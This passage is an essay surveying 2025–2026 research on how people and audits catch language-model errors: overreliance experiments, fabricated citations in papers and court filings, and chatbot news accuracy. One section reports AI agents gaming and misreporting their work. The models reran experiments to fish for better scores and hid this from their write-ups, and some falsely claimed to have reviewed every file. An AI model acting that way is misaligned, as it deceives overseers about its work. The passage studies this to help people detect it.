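A flatter tree could mean that the model removed either support or padding. Huber and Niklaus favour the second explanation because average length fell by 16% and two reviewers preferred the new version 79% of the time. The model also often merged sentences, so the number of premise sentences could fall without any loss of premises. But these measures do not test logic. The best model left in an unexplained claim that GPS could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and it invented extra references for some essays that already had a few.

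Models sometimes write more densely than people. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) found that *New York Times* columns were longer than model-written arguments but contained fewer premises and left more premises unstated. The study suggests that the columnists used more rhetoric, which may be worth reading even though it lowers the premise count.

An essay can seem well argued on its own and still make the same points as other models' essays. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 contributions to *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models' repeated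 points tended to be general and hedged, while people used more concrete ones. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility.

Two people judged whether pairs of main arguments substantially overlapped, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.80, far above the copy-editors' agreement on slop. This supports the view that narrow questions get more reliable answers, though overlap measures originality and not soundness. The human essays may also be unusually varied, because the newspaper invited its contributors and its editors may have looked for people who would disagree.

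### Reports that claim more than the work supports

Some thin arguments are easier to test because there is a record of the underlying work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method and write up the results. The experiment compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

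Both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Fable wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups gave detailed descriptions of methods that did little and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a checker that verified each sentence separately could have passed them. Epoch's reviewers found the omissions by comparing the write-ups with the experiments and the models' notes.

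Two write-ups on one task can't show how common this is. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a simpler case in which 12 models had to review every file in a collection. A log recorded which files each model opened. The models left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the model either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap in its final report, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Tosato also planted defects in the files. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of models that had read everything.

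## Experiments on whether readers notice errors

Unlike Epoch AI's reviewers, most people who read a model's answer have nothing to compare it with unless they go looking. Researchers study how often readers notice errors by giving people answers that contain known mistakes and recording what they do with those answers.

Accepting a wrong answer from a model is called *overreliance*. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on it in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Nearly every study they found measures whether people act on wrong answers, but few measure doubt or checking directly. This makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may have found the error or may just distrust chatbots.

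### An assistant that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

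The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 121 of whom had no assistant. The third had 450 online participants, who each attempted one puzzle without the assistant for comparison. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
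| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, those who consulted it gave its answer 80% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people reach the same tempting wrong answer on their own. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without an assistant to 31.5% with one that was wrong, is a better measure because the experiment randomized both who had an assistant and when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its advice was wrong.

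Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. But the experiment did not observe how carefully people thought, and using the assistant was reasonable. If it was right half the time, average accuracy was about 51% with it and 46% without it. If people would treat a better or worse assistant the same way, these results imply that access to one improves accuracy whenever it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. Participants were poor at telling good advice from bad, rejecting 20% of the wrong advice and 7% of the right advice.

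The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people by giving some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). However, those who rejected it under the limit seldom had time to find the right answer, so only 6% of consultations with a wrong assistant ended in a correct answer.

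In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20%. Pay and feedback therefore reduced deference, but people still followed most of the wrong advice.

However, the table also shows that pay and feedback raised accuracy even more without the assistant than with a wrong one. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points among participants who received pay and feedback, compared with 12 among those who received neither. The exact gap is uncertain because it depends on a single unaided puzzle per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, and people who use chatbots rarely have someone to mark each answer immediately.

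### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave a question blank. Some could also ask the model Step 3.5 Flash for advice, which was almost always wrong.

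The three most striking results come from different parts of the research:

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Abstentions | 44% | 3% | One experiment with 310 people |
| Right answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | All the groups that were not paid for accuracy |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | Unpaid groups in an experiment with 812 people |

The fall in right answers means that some participants gave a wrong answer from the model where they would otherwise have given a right one of their own, so the advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. In the last experiment, which displayed the advice automatically, abstentions fell from 35% to 1%.

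Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they abstained. Under this rule, as on AA-Omniscience, answering makes sense only if one is more than 50% sure. In the experiment that repeated the rule before every question, participants abstained 41% of the time without AI advice and 8% of the time with it. The published averages imply that people with advice lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent. Payment led people to ask for advice less often, and it raised the share of right answers among those with access to advice from 11% to 16%.

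The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions because they expected models to get them wrong. This lets them rule out better information as the reason people abstained less often. The drop in abstentions also shows that people will accept a fluent answer even when it is false.

Because the questions were selected so that the model would fail them, the results don't show how chatbots affect accuracy in general. Anyone who follows advice that is always wrong will be wrong, and the same behaviour with a reliable model would have produced nearly perfect scores. The results don't show that the participants were unreasonable either. They could not know how the questions had been selected, and advice from a source that is usually right is a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the advice is usually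 correct. They also found that three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the six questions correctly.

### Source passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help meant to make a model's answers easier for readers to check, in an experiment with 162 members of the public. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

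A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The rest saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
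| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The groups differed greatly in how well they caught errors, although their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who read explanations accepted most of the wrong answers but also nearly all of the right ones, which were more common. People who saw passages caught the most errors and were faster than those given the full article, but they rejected more right answers.

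The explanations in this experiment were biased. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The result is good evidence against asking a model to defend an answer, but weaker evidence against asking it for an impartial check. People in the passage and explanation groups also couldn't open the article, which readers can often do in practice. The full article's advantage over explanations was clearest for lists and summaries, where the evidence may be spread over several paragraphs.

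Sources and explanations also had different effects in other experiments. According to Blanchard and colleagues, source citations and noticeable inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete. General warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, since it improved error detection across three tasks.

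### Do justifications separate right answers from wrong ones?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning helps readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones, rather than just making every answer more convincing. In the experiment with human readers, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. Each student judged eight answers with reasoning and eight without, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152. That is too small to show that the reasoning made readers less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped.

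For the rest of the study, three language models replaced the readers as judges. The researchers sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without seeing the reasoning. For each group, they calculated how often judges were correct when shown the reasoning, then averaged the four rates. As with balanced accuracy, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5.

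More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. One example is Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. Before the stage of training that used preferences between answers, judges who read the model's reasoning caught 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without it. After that stage, they caught only 60%. This is similar to the earlier finding that training on human preferences made wrong answers more convincing to people.

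Rewriting the reasoning in a simpler, more formal or more structured style did not reliably improve the score, nor did adding expressions of doubt. Adding new information did improve it. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare the answer with several alternative answers and point out disagreements, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

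The judges agreed only moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5, and the researchers did not test factual questions on people. The results are therefore better evidence about what makes errors detectable by software than about what readers would notice.

### When people are free to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask another AI, as chatbot users usually can. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

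Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate than people who consulted fewer, but visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. Because participants chose how to check, this does not show that asking another AI causes better answers. If it did, we would expect each person to do better on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, but they did not. Knowledge of the subject or skill with search tools could explain the difference between people.

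When the chatbot was right, people who consulted more AI sources were more likely to agree with it. When it was wrong, the association between consulting more AI sources and accuracy was small and not statistically significant. This experiment therefore provides no good evidence that a second AI helped people catch the first one's errors.

It also doesn't show that web search is useless, because the researchers wrote most of the questions themselves and chose ones on which online sources conflict. For example, one asked which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which a more famous study tested in 2006. Someone who stops at the first matching page can end up confirming the error. To find out which method works better, an experiment would have to randomly assign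 people to search the web, ask another AI or do neither.

The experiment randomized only the chatbot's tone between participants. Half saw answers that began with "Amazing question!" and contained emojis. This warmer tone roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though just short of statistical significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. The tone did not significantly change how often people chose the right answer.

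How people use a model's text may also indicate whether they will miss its errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, as they ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the model's answers. People who kept more of them in their work tended to skip the initial reading, paste whole sections and return repeatedly to the model's answers. Some had hesitated over an error and asked the model about it, but eventually accepted it. People who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted.

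These are correlations, so they don't show that making people read first would help them catch more errors. The setup probably also encouraged participants to rely on the model, because the time limits made its help necessary and they were told their pay could be cut if they didn't use it.

### Does help from AI weaken unaided judgment?

A chatbot could help people spot false claims while teaching them nothing, or even make them worse at doing so alone. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this at the MIT Media Lab over four weeks. Their 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, a participant did the following:

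1. Judged four items alone.
2. Discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, then judged them again.
3. Judged four new items alone.

The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right verdict, and had removed in advance the items it misjudged. Discussing items with it raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

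The study by Rani and colleagues does not establish that the chatbot damaged anyone's skills, because it had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI. Participants may have become bored or tired, particularly by the end of a 40-minute session. The researchers also divided a pool of only 49 items among the sessions, so the last sessions may have had harder items. They acknowledge that they need a group without AI to separate these explanations.

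The judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because they came two weeks after the last conversation. Accuracy on these judgments fell by 6.8 points from the first session to the last, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that three sessions with this chatbot did not teach people to spot fake news, and much weaker evidence that the sessions made people worse at it.

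How the chatbot conducted the conversation may matter. *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, an MIT Media Lab summary for general readers, reports that participants tended to judge better unaided when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse when it had answered immediately. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy on fake items was 0.29, only just statistically significant. The researchers examined many conversational habits at once, so one or two such results could arise by chance. They also did not assign participants to a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave answers.

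### Stakes, expertise and time

Most participants in these experiments had little incentive to be careful. The largest reward for a right answer was 20 cents and a lottery ticket, and mistakes had no consequences after the session. Someone checking a drug dose or a contract has a much stronger reason to be careful. But even people with strong incentives don't always check, and some lawyers have filed invented citations in court.

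The participants were also mostly students and online volunteers who worked on unfamiliar material. Experts may recognise a false claim without looking anything up, but none of these experiments tested this. Expertise may not stop people from losing skills, however. Shaw and Nave cite research which found that doctors who repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies (camera examinations of the inside of the body) could become worse at diagnosis without it. Members of the public can struggle to use even a capable model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of ten medical scenarios in which people with a chatbot identified the condition less often than the chatbot did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual sources.

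Time pressure in a laboratory also differs from time pressure at work. A 30-second limit on a puzzle prevents people from thinking, but an employee with a long report to check by the afternoon has to decide which claims to check. In the experiment with source passages, someone else had already split the text into 15 short answers and supplied the relevant source for each.

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in many everyday uses. In the experiment with source passages, 30% of answers were wrong, compared with about half in the puzzles and nearly all in the film questions. When only one answer in fifty is wrong, readers have less reason to check each answer and less practice at spotting mistakes, but they are also right to accept most answers. None of these experiments compared frequent errors with rare ones, so they can't show whether people become less watchful as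 models improve.

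## Errors found in published documents and deployed chatbots

If readers overlook a model's errors in experiments, some errors should also survive in documents that people have signed, filed or published. Researchers audit such documents for errors and most often check the references, because a program can look up whether a cited work exists much more easily than whether a sentence is true.

### An audit of 111 million references

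The broadest of these audits, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and from a random 10% of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The preprint servers were arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv, which covers biology, and SSRN, which covers social science and law.

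Most of the work lay in ruling out real references that a simple search would miss. The researchers set aside references without a title and took the rest through three stages:

1. A program searched for each title in two large academic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, ignoring small spelling differences and missing subtitles. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed references to news articles, official reports and other non-academic works, and corrected titles that the program had extracted badly. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
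3. The program searched Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed the work itself or if at least three papers cited the same title. One citation was not enough, because a fabricated reference can enter Google Scholar through the paper that contains it.

A reference that fails all three stages may still be real. It may point to an obscure journal in another language, for example, or have a garbled title. Such references made up a small and fairly steady share of the total before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used that month as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. If a collection has $R_t$ references in month $t$, and the unmatched share has risen by $\epsilon_t$ since the baseline month, the estimated number of non-existent references is

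$$N_t = R_t \cdot \epsilon_t .$$

They calculated $\epsilon_t$ by comparing references to the same journals and conferences, so a shift towards citing poorly indexed journals should not raise it.

| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated non-existent references that month |
|---|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

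The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932. The data end in August, so this figure includes a projection for the last four months that assumes exponential growth. The researchers consider the estimate conservative, partly because the program accepts any reference with a real title, even if its other details are wrong.

### Why the excess cannot convict an author

Statisticians estimate heatwave deaths in a similar way. They might compare deaths in a hot week with those in a normal one and estimate that the heat killed 400 people, but they can't tell from that total which of the dead would have lived in cooler weather.

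Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every 100,000 references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 700 do now. The excess is 400, so about 57% of the unmatched references are fabricated. An editor who treated every unmatched reference as a fabrication would be wrong 43% of the time. Zhao and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate the chance that an unmatched reference is fabricated,

$$p_t = \frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t + u_0},$$

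where $u_0$ is the baseline share. To test the formula, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection. According to the supplement to Zhao and colleagues' paper, the share they judged to be non-existent was broadly consistent with it.

The method assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. Slow indexing could have raised it, since databases have had less time to list the works that the newest papers cite. The students' searches count against this explanation, because they were not limited to the databases.

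Evidence also suggests that language models are a major cause of non-existent references. Rates are higher in arXiv fields whose abstracts look more machine-written (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers. But careless authors may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to copy references they have not read, so the correlation may overstate the chatbot's effect.

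When an audit identifies particular papers as citing nonexistent work, people need to check each suspected case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a check by *Nature* of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. A commercial tool ranked them by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s news team examined the top 100. The team found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist and that the references in 22 were genuine. It could not reach a conclusion about the other 13.

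Free tools also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

Some cases are hard to classify even after a person has checked them. Naddaf and Quill describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who searches for fabricated papers, learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named the wrong journal and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said a language model had suggested the citation, and the journal corrected it in March 2026.

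### Thinly spread, and seldom removed

Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is what we would expect if many authors accept a chatbot's suggestions without looking up each one, rather than if a small number of authors with mostly invented bibliographies produced the whole increase.

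Papers with fabricated references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. The fabricated references tend to credit established researchers. Where a cited name matched a real person, that person had, on average, 69% more publications than authors cited in comparable genuine references.

arXiv's moderators screen submissions, but they do not normally check the reference list. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of non-existent references in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected, so an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still reached the site.

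The researchers also took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in those versions. The sample excludes manuscripts that journals rejected, including any rejected for invented references, so journals may catch more than the other 15%.

Other evidence suggests that such rejections are common. One editor told Naddaf and Quill about rejecting a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The company whose tool was used in *Nature*'s check reported that the tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work. Those submissions came from pilot programmes with publishers, so they may not be typical.

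Corrections after publication are rare. Maxim Topaz, who led another large audit, told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Why a second large audit found far fewer

For *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) scanned nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

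PubMed, a biomedical index, assigns an identifier to each article it lists. For each reference, their program retrieved the record for the cited identifier and compared the record's title with the cited one. Claude 3.5 Haiku then screened out harmless mismatches, such as informally shortened titles. The program searched four databases for the remaining titles and classified a reference as fabricated if none listed the title. If the work existed but the identifier was wrong, the program recorded an ordinary reference error.

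| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Unmatched references above the 2022 baseline | Individual references that failed every check |
| References covered | Academic references with a title | References with a PubMed identifier |
| Main result | Share of references | Share of papers with at least one |
| Can it name a faulty reference? | No | Yes, with some mistakes |

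Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly one reference in 7,700 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27% of references, or one in 370, which is about 20 times higher.

Much of this gap probably exists because Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no identifier. Most of these were websites, books and similar sources, but an invented article usually has no identifier either, so the audit could examine only fabrications that carried a real article's identifier. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and found that 91% of the program's verdicts of fabrication were right, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 were wrong. Nobody measured how many fabrications the program missed.

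Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz's group saw the sharpest increase in mid-2024, which is also when the excess in Zhao and colleagues' data began to rise most steeply. The two audits' methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on timing is good evidence that the increase is real.

Rates at computer science conferences seem to be higher. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about one in twenty papers at two leading conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Their count includes references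 with real titles but largely wrong author lists, which Zhao and colleagues' method accepts. They used RefChecker, but excluded minor errors and had it search the web again for doubtful cases. One scan cost about four cents per paper.

None of these audits checks whether cited works support the claims they are cited for. On HalluHard's research questions, models more often cited a real work that did not support the claim than gave a faulty reference, so counting non-existent works probably finds only a minority of the citation errors in print.

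### Court filings

No index covers every court filing, so an equivalent audit of legal documents would be much harder. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, instead keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve citations of nonexistent cases. The first prominent American example dates from 2023, but the database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

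The database had 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to the web note *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October. It grew by about five cases a day both before and after June, so the rate was high but roughly steady during 2026.

Of the 50 most recent cases listed in late January 2026, more than half involved people who represented themselves, and nearly all the rest involved lawyers. At least one invented case appeared in 47 of the 50, and 24 included false quotations or misrepresented material. Many courts only issued a warning, but one in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to tell bar associations or law students about the experience.

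We can't tell from these numbers whether lawyers are more careful than people without a lawyer, because nobody knows how many filings by each group used AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues which found that even specialist legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In a California case in Charlotin's list, a lawyer cited a non-existent case that had come from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service. The court accepted that the error was inadvertent and imposed no penalty.

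The database misses every fabrication that nobody noticed. It also leaves out fabrications that a lawyer removed before filing and, with a few exceptions, allegations that the court did not rule on. In one Kansas case, the court did not establish whether a brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two. The count may rise because judges and opposing lawyers have started checking more citations, even if the share of filings with invented cases stays the same.

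### A refunded government report

Consultancy reports do not usually go through peer review, and no opposing lawyer has a reason to check them. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report on the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

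Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, exposed the errors after noticing that the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. The discovery depended partly on luck, because a reader who did not know the supposed author would have had little reason to doubt the reference.

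### Grading chatbots' answers to the news

Chatbots are easier to examine from outside because anyone can ask them questions and grade the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers.

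"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. This figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not a rate of factual errors. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

In 2026 the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. About 30% of the answers contained a factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. For answers about elections, the share was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

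The rise from 20% to 30% doesn't show that chatbots became less accurate. Forum AI counted any verifiable error, such as a wrong date, while the broadcasters' figure covers only major problems. The questions and models also differed. Forum AI used LLM judges, which agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so the judges may have marked some correct statements as errors.

### Asking the same question for ten weeks

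Most tests ask each question once. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in seven, a single test has a 6 in 7 chance of missing the problem. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Staff compared the chatbots' answers with their own and assessed them for accuracy, openness about sources and doubts, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

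Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as asylum support. The faults were of the following kinds:

- *Outdated facts*. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or did not recognise that a policy or figure had changed.
- *Missing caveats*. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several chatbots gave one country's rule as if it applied to all four.
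- *Inconsistency*. In a handful of cases, answers to the same question clearly conflicted, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

Outdated facts and missing caveats can affect what someone claims or pays. Repeating the questions gives much stronger evidence about consistency, but it doesn't make 22 questions representative of everything people ask.

The consumer organisation Which? found errors in chatbots' answers about travel. Copilot wrote that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed, which is false. ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries, a group of European states with shared border rules, but only visitors who need a visa must have it.

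Chatbots did less well when Full Fact's journalists asked them about false claims and fake images circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave its journalists misinformation, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. In the same month, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described how the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and did better than both search engines and the AI summaries above search results.

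A chatbot can also repeat errors written by another model. Before the November 2026 US elections, *The Washington Post* found AI-generated voter guides that invented races, mixed up candidates and put voters in the wrong congressional districts. Some chatbots repeated false information from AI-generated websites, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026).

### Google's AI Overviews

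AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above many search results, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. The start-up Oumi tested them with 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA. The summaries gave the right answer 85% of the time in the first test and 91% in a later one. The improvement is probably real because both tests used the same questions.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's answer key, or 130 answers, is wrong. Oumi counted about 390 answers as wrong in the later test, so mistakes in the key could account for up to a third of the apparent errors.

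The more serious objection is that SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so AI Overviews may be wrong much less often than 9% of the time on everyday searches. The audits by the broadcasters, Forum AI and Full Fact don't measure the everyday error rate either, because their staff chose the questions. Measuring it would require a random sample of real users' questions, graded by people who could look up the facts. Google could draw that sample from its search records, but outside auditors can't.

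## Advice to writers and students, and whether it works

Libraries, journals and courts have responded to false statements and fabricated references by telling people to check what a model writes. Most of the methods they recommend began as ways of judging websites, years before ChatGPT came out.

### Lateral reading and SIFT

*Lateral reading* means leaving a text to see what other sources say about its claims or its author. The name refers to the browser tabs a reader opens beside the original page. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described the technique in *Reading Less and Learning More* after watching 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, and many trusted an official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers soon left to find out who was behind the site,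 and reached better conclusions in less time.

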